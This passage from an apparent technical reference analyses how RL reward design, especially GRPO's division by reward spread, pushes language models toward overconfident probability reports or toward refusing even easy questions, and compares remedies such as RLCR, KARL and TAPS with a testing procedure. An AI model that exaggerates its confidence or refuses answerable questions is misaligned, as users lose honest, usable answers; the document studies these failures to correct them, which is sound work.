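These chances always add up to 1, and each is an equal share plus a scaled-down version of Kilgour and Gerchak's payment. If the score is 1 minus the squared distance, the forecaster who believes the chance is 80% wins 50.5% of the time by reporting 80% and 48.5% by reporting 100%.

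Subtracting the others' average score keeps a forecaster honest, but dividing each contestant's score by the total would reward dishonesty, because the total depends on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 50% chance and her only rival reports 100%. Witkowski and colleagues calculate that she would win 71% of the time with an honest report and 74% of the time if she reported 80%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero, so she wins with either report. Her report therefore affects her chance of winning only if the event happens, and in that case a higher report scores better.

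Luck plays a large part in the lottery. No contestant's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster facing 99 rivals who are always completely wrong would win only 2% of the time. An organizer can reduce the role of luck by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Contestants still do best by reporting their true beliefs if they regard the events as independent, but finding a good forecaster this way can take a huge number of events.

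Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, worked out how many. Suppose the organizer wants a 95% chance of choosing, from 100 contestants, one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. Their formulas give the following numbers of events as sufficient:

| Method | Events |
|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone were honest | about 1,500 |
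| Lotteries, by the original analysis | about 18 million |
| Lotteries, by Frongillo and colleagues' analysis | about 440,000 |

These are upper bounds, so fewer events may be enough in practice. But with the lotteries, the number of events needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of contestants, while with honest contestants it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

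Frongillo and colleagues also describe a method that needs far fewer events if the organizer accepts reports that are only approximately honest. It uses an algorithm from machine learning to make each contestant's chance of winning change only gradually with their scores. For any report far from a contestant's true belief, there is then another report that is better whatever the rivals do.

A developer training a language model doesn't need a lottery, because an advantage can be any positive or negative number. Using this lottery to give one report in each group a prize would produce the same average update as centring, up to a constant factor, but with much more noise.

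### Two reports, one outcome

Standard GRPO subtracts the mean score and then divides by the spread. Suppose a model states two different probabilities for the same event. The higher one scores better if the event happens, and the lower one scores better if it doesn't. As with one attempt and one abstention, dividing by the spread gives the better one an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however close their scores were. If the event happens with probability q, the expected advantage of the higher one is 2q − 1. This is positive whenever q is above 0.5, even if the lower probability equals q. Training then favors the higher of any two stated probabilities on average, until the model always states the highest value allowed. If q is below 0.5, the stated probabilities fall to the lowest value allowed.

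For example, take q = 0.6, the Brier score, and reports of 0.6 and 0.99:

| Outcome | Probability | Advantage of reporting 0.99, centred | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 60% | 0.08 | 1 |
| It doesn't | 40% | −0.31 | −1 |
| Expected value | | −0.08 | 0.2 |

Centring correctly discourages the exaggerated report, but division encourages it. The Brier score's heavy penalty for confident errors has no effect because only the order of the two scores counts, just as in a contest with a single prize. (This is an elementary derivation made for this reference, not a published result.)

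If a model gives a probability of 0.99 whenever q is above 0.5, a user who accepts only answers with a stated probability above 0.75 will accept all of those answers, so the user's effective threshold on q is 0.5.

### Why larger groups also exaggerate

In larger groups, the size of the differences between scores matters again, but Bereket and Leskovec show that division still favors overconfident reports. Let σ₁ be the typical spread of the scores in a group if the event happens, and σ₀ the spread if it doesn't. In large groups, dividing by the spread has roughly the same effect as replacing the true odds of the event, q/(1 − q), with

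q/(1 − q) × σ₀/σ₁.

If most reports are above 0.5, σ₀ is larger than σ₁. For example, reports of 0.8 and 0.9 have Brier rewards of −0.04 and −0.01 if the event happens, but −0.64 and −0.81 if it doesn't. Dividing by σ₀ or σ₁ therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward.

Bereket and Leskovec simulated this for q = 0.7 and groups of 1,000, using the logarithmic score. Division caused almost no bias when the reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1. It favored higher reports when the reports were concentrated around 0.7, and the bias was even stronger when they were already overconfident, so the model's exaggeration reinforces itself. The Brier score produced a similar pattern.

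A short calculation shows how far this can go. If the reports cluster tightly around some value r, then σ₀/σ₁ is close to r/(1 − r) for any smooth, strictly proper score. Division therefore multiplies the true odds by the odds the model currently reports. For an event with q = 0.7:

| Reports cluster around | Report that training favors |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.93 | 0.97 |

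A model that has just become honest immediately has a reason to exaggerate. Real training moves the reports gradually rather than jumping from row to row, but in the same direction. (This too is an elementary calculation, not a published result. It ignores the tiny constant that GRPO adds to the divisor, which matters only when the reports are nearly identical.)

### A simulated task and a biology task

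Bereket and Leskovec tested four training methods on two tasks, with the logarithmic score as the reward. In the simulated task, they randomly assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories. Each category had a randomly chosen probability that the answer to a question was "yes". The "language model" was a table that learned how often to state each probability from 0.01 to 0.99 in each category.

In the other task, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, predicted the results of real experiments. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. The model received the name of one of these genes and the names of 15 other genes that marked a pattern of activity in the cell. It had to state the probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the first gene would strongly affect that pattern. The effect was strong in half the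 cases, and the test genes were not in the training set. Each group contained four reports.

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, after sorting the predictions into ten bins. The ranking score is the chance that a random "yes" case got a higher probability than a random "no" case, counting ties as half.

| Task | Method | Calibration error | Ranking score | Accuracy |
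|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| | GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| | RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| | PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% |
| CRISPR | Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| | GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| | RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| | PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the simulated task, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below 0.5. These extreme values explain the size of the error. If true probabilities are spread evenly, those above 0.5 average 0.75, which is 0.24 less than the reported 0.99.

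Accuracy was almost the same for all four methods because it depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below 50%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Standard GRPO's lower ranking scores mean that it also lost information. A decision maker may be able to correct for a forecaster who always turns 70% into 80%, but not for a model that turns both 55% and 95% into 99%.

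GRPO limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. Bereket and Leskovec also checked whether these limits caused the overconfidence. The simulated results were nearly identical with and without them, and the three models that were well calibrated on the CRISPR task were trained with them.

The CRISPR result for standard GRPO may be worse than a careful developer would get. For the other methods, the researchers used the version of the model that scored best on separate validation questions. For standard GRPO, they used the version from the same training step, although its validation score had started falling much earlier, because they wanted to see where training would lead. Stopping early might have limited the damage, but the falling score is evidence that training was moving the model away from honest reports.

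### More than two possible outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec's analysis covers yes-or-no events. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended it to questions with several possible outcomes and found that division doesn't always sharpen the probabilities. Let q_k be the true probability of outcome k, given the evidence the model has found, and σ_k the spread of the scores if that outcome occurs. They prove two things for a strictly proper score:

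- Centring multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, so the honest report remains the target.
- In very large groups, division moves the target to probabilities proportional to q_k/σ_k (again leaving out the tiny constant in the divisor). The target remains honest only if all the spreads are equal.

The effect depends on which outcomes have the larger spreads. With made-up spreads and true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the formula gives:

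| Spreads for the three outcomes | Target after division | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | None |
| 1, 2, 2 | 67%, 20%, 13% | Sharper |
| 1.5, 1, 1 | 40%, 36%, 24% | Flatter |
| 2, 1, 2 | 38%, 46%, 15% | A different favorite |

Ye and colleagues show that the target becomes sharper if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. Otherwise it can become flatter or shift towards particular outcomes.

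Flattening can also happen with yes-or-no events. If q = 0.7 but the reports cluster around 0.4, the target is about 0.61. Because the target is above the reports, the reports rise, and the target rises with them. For tightly clustered reports, the flattening is therefore temporary, and overconfidence follows. This fits what Bereket and Leskovec observed.

Ye and colleagues' result describes the direction of a single update when every report in the group relies on the same evidence. But in their system, AlphaBet, the model searches for evidence before each forecast, so reports in a group may rely on different articles. They therefore also tested the effect of division in training.

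### Forecasting real events

AlphaBet trains GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to forecast news events. The model searches an archive of articles published up to a given date, reads some of them, runs calculations and states a probability for each outcome. The training set contained 1,028 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, each asked at 3 to 10 different dates before the result was known. The reward was based on the Brier score. Training subtracted the mean reward of each group of 16 answers from each answer's reward, but did not divide by the standard deviation.

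The tests covered events from March to May 2026, after the training period. The Brier error here is the sum of the squared errors for all the outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Brier error | FutureX accuracy | Brier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
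| AlphaBet, one date per question | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Most of the improvement came from stating better probabilities rather than finding better evidence. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier error was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those the trained model had found lowered the error by only 0.01 to 0.02. Still, the trained model did worse than the crowd on Forecast-Dojo, with a logarithmic score about 0.4 lower on average.

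To test division, Ye and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the method divided by the spread. One pair had the Brier reward and the other had the logarithmic one. After 39 training steps, each model made 3,188 forecasts on Forecast-Dojo:

| Reward | Division | Brier error | Average log score | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
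| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Both scores were clearly worse with division. Unusable forecasts, which got the worst possible score, account for about half of the difference in Brier error under the Brier reward and none of it under the logarithmic reward. Under the logarithmic reward, division raised the error to about the level of giving every outcome an equal probability.

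Ye and colleagues then compared only the forecasts that were usable in both runs of a pair. The models trained without division still had significantly better scores, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Division had made the stated probabilities too extreme, as in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, although in theory it can also flatten them.

The logarithmic reward was not quite proper, because Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to avoid infinite penalties. A model that estimated an outcome's chance at 0.05% would therefore do slightly better by reporting zero. The Brier reward needs no such floor, and division made the probabilities too extreme under that reward too.

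## Choose a remedy and test the trained model

Some remedies change how training compares answers, others change the reward, and two remove "I don't know" from training. Each leaves some of the problems unsolved, so developers need to test the trained model whichever remedy they choose.

### Drop the division by spread

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's average reward and make no other adjustment. If each response's reward depends only on that response, this returns the effective threshold to t\*, so the error penalty λ has its intended effect. It also stops training from pushing stated probabilities to extremes.

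Keeping the division can leave a designer with little control over how often a model abstains. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with Wei and colleagues' method, which uses standard GRPO. They trained each model with Wei and colleagues' three rewards for abstaining, which have break-even points of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and tested it on three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. Division can explain why coverage barely changed in most combinations, but not why it rose with the reward for abstaining in the ninth, so something else also affected these runs.

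The main drawback of dropping the division is extra tuning. With λ = 9, a single wrong answer among seven right ones gets a centred advantage of −8.75, while division keeps every advantage in a group of eight within ±2.65. A developer may need to lower the learning rate, or can instead divide all rewards by one constant, such as 1 + λ, which doesn't change the threshold.

Dropping the division doesn't help when every answer in a group gets the same reward, or when the reward depends on the other answers. It also doesn't stop hard questions from teaching a model to refuse easy ones, and can even expose that problem, as an example below shows.

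### Require an answer and a stated confidence

Another remedy is to make the model answer every question in training and state the probability that its answer is right, so it can't learn to say "I don't know" to everything. The developer or user then hides answers whose stated probability is too low.

A proper scoring rule is not enough as the reward, because the model chooses its answer as well as the probability it states. Under the Brier score, an honest model whose answer has probability q of being right loses q(1 − q) on average. This loss is 0.16 at q = 0.2 and 0 at q = 0, so a model with a 20% chance of being right would score better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

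Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a right answer. In their method, RLCR, a response with stated confidence r earns

- 1 − (1 − r)² if the answer is right
- −r² if it is wrong.

An honest report then earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. This rises with q, so the model scores highest by giving its most likely answer and stating the true probability. Damani and colleagues prove that a similar reward works with any bounded proper score. The logarithmic score is unbounded and can fail. With one point for being right, a model that honestly reports a 20% chance of being right would average about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would score 0.

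Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness a weight above 1. If a right answer earns α points before the Brier penalty, then for the same stated confidence r, a right answer scores α − 1 + 2r more than a wrong one:

| Weight α | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Brier score alone) | −1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 (RLCR) | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

With a weight of 1, right and wrong answers earn the same reward when the model states zero confidence. The best policy is still to answer well and report confidence honestly, but a model that has learned to state zero confidence on a hard question gets no signal to improve its answer. With any weight above 1, a right answer earns more than a wrong one even at zero confidence.

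Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with a modified version of GRPO, once on math and once on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
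| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Math | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the tasks used for training. On other tasks it roughly halved the calibration error, but the remaining average gap of more than 0.2 between confidence and accuracy is still large for a user who wants to hide every answer with confidence below 0.75.

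The model also wrote 249 tokens per HotpotQA question instead of 92, because it analyzed its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Telling it to skip the analysis cut the output to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to do the same analysis helped much less, leaving its error at 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

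Che and colleagues used a weight of 2 on the same mix of questions that had made their models stop answering when they could abstain. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier error fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier error of 0.05.

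Che and colleagues took their confidence figures from a probe, a small linear function of the model's internal activations, rather than from a number the model wrote. They attribute the smaller model's remaining refusals to the probe, since the model could answer those easy questions more than 90% of the time. They also warn against giving every confidence below t\* the same score. In their simulations, this removed the training signal below t\*, and the learned confidence drifted to the threshold.

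### What a stated confidence tracks

A model's stated confidence may measure something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence, and only then told them that they could either show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

Kumaran measured how well a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later show or withhold an answer, and how well it predicted whether the answer was right, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answer tokens showed no such gap.

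For the models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision (median 0.64) but barely predicted correctness (median 0.49). A high stated confidence may therefore partly mean that the model is ready to stand by its answer.

This is a reason to test a model's confidence reports, but it doesn't refute RLCR, because Kumaran studied general-purpose models that other developers had already trained. On the same measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, Damani and colleagues' model scored 0.69 on HotpotQA after RLCR, compared with 0.50 after training with the right-or-wrong reward. A score of 0.69 is still far from perfect, and a model can be well calibrated on average but only moderately good at identifying its own mistakes.

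### Adjust the reward for abstaining to each question

Three methods keep "I don't know" in training but vary the reward for it with the difficulty of the question, which they estimate from the group of answers being compared.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from standard GRPO with an error penalty of 1 and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempts that were right. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt failed and −1 if every attempt succeeded. Pan and colleagues first put the adjustment into the reward, but that changed the group's average and spread and weakened the signal from rare right answers, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Adding it after the advantages are computed leaves the attempts' advantages unchanged.

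On average the adjustment equals 1 − 2q, which changes sign at q = 0.5. That is already the break-even point for a penalty of 1, so TIAR strengthens the threshold without moving it. For a different penalty, the matching adjustment would be λ − (1 + λ)p̂. (This is an elementary calculation, not a published result.)

The measured gains are small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that includes unanswerable and unclear questions, the model trained with TIAR abstained more accurately than the one trained with the fixed penalty on 17 of 31 subsets, and their average accuracy was almost the same. Each result comes from one run. Performance collapsed when Pan and colleagues scaled the adjustment by 0.3, but not when they scaled it by 0.5 or used it at full strength, which suggests the method is unstable.

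*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It handles abstentions separately, giving each one the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor. This factor is high when many answers are wrong and can turn negative when many are abstentions.

The attempts' advantages add up to zero, so the sign of this factor determines whether abstaining becomes more common. In a group with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the factor is about 0.33, so training encourages abstaining on a question that the model usually gets right. Once abstentions are common, the factor turns negative and training discourages them.

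A simple calculation shows that, in large groups, a model that learned each question separately would settle at answering 38% of the time when q = 0.2, 56% when q = 0.5 and 71% when q = 0.8. The model would neither always abstain nor always guess, but there is no threshold of q above which it answers, and the designer has no λ to set. UCPO also discards groups that don't contain both a right and a wrong answer, including those with only wrong answers and abstentions, which provide the clearest training signal for when to abstain.

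On math problems, UCPO raised the share of Qwen3 8B's attempted answers that were correct from 75.6% with a right-or-wrong reward to 79.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 20.1% to 28.5%. When Llama was trained with a fixed reward of 0.5 or more for abstaining, it abstained on nearly every problem. On multiple-choice tests, UCPO again made attempted answers more accurate, but it lowered both models' combined scores, which also penalize abstaining too often. Llama's score fell from 49.3 to 43.1 and Qwen's from 73.0 to 70.8.

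### KARL's reward is a contest

Gao and colleagues proposed KARL after finding that a fixed penalty could drive models into constant abstention. Its reward depends on whether any answer in the group is right:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer in the group | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer in the group | – | −1 | 1 |

An abstention therefore wins only if all its rivals fail. Suppose the other G − 1 responses are independent attempts. An attempt earns 1 with probability q, while an abstention earns 1 with probability (1 − q)^(G − 1). Attempting pays when

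q > (1 − q)^(G − 1).

In groups of eight, this puts the threshold at about 0.20. It is 0.32 in groups of four and 0.05 in groups of 64, because with more rivals it is more likely that one of them is right. These figures are for centring alone, and dividing by the spread moves the threshold for groups of eight only to about 0.22. If the attempts are instead all right or all wrong together, the threshold is 0.5. It is also 0.5 under centring if the other seven responses all abstain. (These derivations were made for this reference and are not published results.)

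The group size and shared mistakes, rather than λ, thus determine how readily the model guesses. A developer who doubles the group size to get a steadier training signal also makes the model guess more readily.

Gao and colleagues' results fit a reward that is lenient towards guessing. On Natural Questions, the trained models scored:

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
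|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Penalty of 1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 | −46.3 |

Across both models and the four factual and science question sets, KARL beats the fixed penalty in seven of eight comparisons when a wrong answer loses 1 point, but in only two of eight when it loses 3. KARL does preserve accuracy better, and Llama gave more right answers after training with it than before.

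KARL trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to attempt an answer, and the rest use KARL's reward. In the second, every question uses KARL's reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not bring abstention back because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

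### Start with a low penalty and raise it

Bottman and Oblomkov's schedule follows a similar order, for rewards that depend only on the response itself. The developer rewards attempts generously at first, then lowers the reward once the model has improved enough to do well at the lower rate. For abstention, this means starting with a low λ. If the model treats all questions alike, the highest safe penalty is q/(1 − q), which rises from 2.3 to 4 if the average q rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during training.

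They tested the schedule on their logic puzzles, with a final payoff ratio that would have favored bluffing in the starting model.

| Puzzles | Schedule | Runs | Lowest share of honest verdicts at the final ratio | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | Final ratio throughout | 4 | 6–48% | 68–85% |
| | Generous, then cut | 1 | 89% | 89–99% |
| Three-level | Final ratio throughout | 3 | 4–15% | 20–47% |
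| | Generous, then cut | 3 | at least 67% | 78–82% |

The first phase must reward the model for being right. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random during that phase, the model did not improve at the two-level puzzles. After the cut, its share of honest verdicts dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%.

They did not try the schedule on abstention, and Gao and colleagues' experiment shows how it could fail. If λ starts so low that the model stops saying "I don't know", raising it later won't help because there are no such responses left to reinforce. Rewarding abstention on some questions from the start, as KARL does, would reduce that risk. The schedule also requires extra training and repeated measurements of q, and it can't make a high final penalty workable if the model neither becomes accurate enough nor learns to tell easy questions from hard ones.

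### Leave abstention out of training

Zhang and colleagues train the model only to be accurate, then use a separate confidence estimator to withhold answers that score below a chosen threshold. They call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS).

When two methods answer the same share of questions, one can make fewer errors only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. With Wei and colleagues' method and a reward of zero for abstaining, the untrained model got 84.3% of the withheld questions wrong. The share was about the same, 84.6%, when the untrained model's answers were withheld using semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The remaining advantage of abstention training came from better answers, which ordinary accuracy training can also provide.

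The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrong, excluding abstentions and averaged over three models and three question sets. Each row compares the methods when they answer the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model. R-Tuning is an older method that teaches models to copy the response "I don't know" for questions they had answered incorrectly.

| Abstention training | Its error rate | Untrained model with a probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
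|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| Wei and colleagues, abstention earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

TAPS with a probe is only slightly better than Wei and colleagues' method, winning 17 of 27 comparisons across the three rewards for abstaining. Its main advantage is that a developer can change the coverage by moving the threshold, without retraining.

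The estimator also has drawbacks. Semantic entropy needs several answers per question and can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs graded answers, and developers must refit it after training. Accuracy training often made Llama's own confidence signals much less informative, while a refitted probe still worked well. The underlying model also still guesses at everything, so anyone who uses it without the estimator gets those guesses.

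A threshold set on one kind of question may fail on another. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked models whether their own answers were true and used graded questions to convert their replies into probabilities. When the graded questions came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, a threshold of 0.75 let through 29% of the answers, and the result scored worse than never answering. When the datasets were swapped, the threshold withheld too many answers but did less harm.

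### A procedure for testing

The following steps work for any method that gives the model a choice between answering and abstaining.

1. **Measure q before training.** Make the model answer every question several times, and grade the answers with the grader that training will use. With 16 answers, an estimate of q = 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.11, so pool similar questions. Sort the questions by q using half of the answers and estimate each pool's q from the other half, so that lucky questions don't distort the result.
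2. **Log the kinds of group.** Count how many groups contain right answers, wrong answers, abstentions, and each combination of these. If few contain all three, an algorithm that divides by the spread will largely ignore the size of λ. If few contain abstentions, the model has little chance to learn when to abstain.
3. **Add up the advantages of the attempts in each group.** Under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO, a group's advantages sum to zero, so a positive total for the attempts means that the group encourages answering. Average these totals for each pool. The q at which the average changes sign is the effective threshold. This needs only sampled and graded answers, so a developer can do it before any training.
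4. **Track coverage as well as mean reward.** Do this separately for easy and hard questions, because mean reward can rise while coverage collapses.
5. **Plot the attempt rate against q after training.** Measure q again by making the trained model answer everything, since training may have changed it. A steep rise shows where the model has learned to switch. A flat line means that it has learned a general tendency to answer or abstain. The test needs plenty of questions near t\*, or the plot will show only a wide gap in which the switch occurs.
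6. **Repeat with another λ and another group size.** With centring and a reward that depends only on the response, the threshold from step 3 should follow λ/(1 + λ) and ignore G. If it barely moves with λ, look for division by the spread or a reward based on rank. If it moves with G, look for division or a reward that depends on the other answers.

### An invented example

Suppose a team wants a model to answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, so the team sets λ = 3. The team samples responses in groups of four, and the untrained model attempts every question half of the time. The measurements below are invented, and the totals are calculated from them, assuming that attempts succeed independently.

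| Questions | Share of the training set | q | Total advantage of the attempts, centred | Total after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| Medium | 20% | 0.6 | −0.45 | 0.12 |
| Hard | 40% | 0.3 | −1.35 | −0.80 |
| Whole set | 100% | 0.6 | −0.45 | 0.18 |

With division, training encourages the model to answer medium questions, which the team wanted it to decline. Centring without division encourages the right behaviour on all three kinds of question. But averaged over the whole set, it discourages answering, so if the model mainly learns one tendency for all questions, it will start refusing easy ones too. Division had hidden this problem by weakening the penalty, so removing it could make a model that guesses too much refuse almost every question.

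The mean reward would not warn the team:

| What the trained model answers | Coverage | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | −0.60 |
| Easy and medium questions | 60% | 0.12 |
| Easy questions only | 40% | 0.24 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |

Going from answering everything to answering nothing achieves 71% of the possible improvement in reward.

To confirm the cause, the team repeats step 3 with other settings, using questions with many different values of q:

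| Setting | Effective threshold, centred | Effective threshold after division |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 3, groups of 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| λ = 9, groups of 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| λ = 3, groups of 8 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

With division, tripling the penalty moves the threshold less than doubling the group size does, so the team should drop the division. It should not start at λ = 3, though, because with an average q of 0.6, centring favors answering overall only while λ is below 1.5. The team could start at λ = 1, check that the model still abstains on hard questions, and raise the penalty as the model learns to tell easy questions from hard ones. If it answers fewer easy questions anyway, training it to state its confidence is safer.

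### Test the model with other prompts

A model that passes these tests may still behave differently when the prompt's wording changes. Moon examined 12 versions of openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that stated the scoring rule and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, equivalent to λ = 3, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%.

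With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention, lowering it by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more. Kalai and colleagues' larger models abstained more as the threshold rose, so this failure may be less severe in stronger models.

Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.037. Poor knowledge of their own accuracy therefore can't fully explain why the models ignored the threshold, though some of them also considered their own opinion of the answer.

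Moon then trained one model on examples of when to answer at different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not in the training examples, the model answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered to 93–94%. A developer should therefore repeat the final plot of attempt rate against q with several prompt wordings, including some with no mention of abstaining.

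How the grader counts abstentions can also change the result. Some models express doubt without a standard phrase such as "I don't know", and a program that searches for such phrases missed nearly all abstentions in three of the four model families that Moon studied. On a random sample of 240 replies that Moon labeled, a language model grader agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time, while the program agreed 83.8% of the time.
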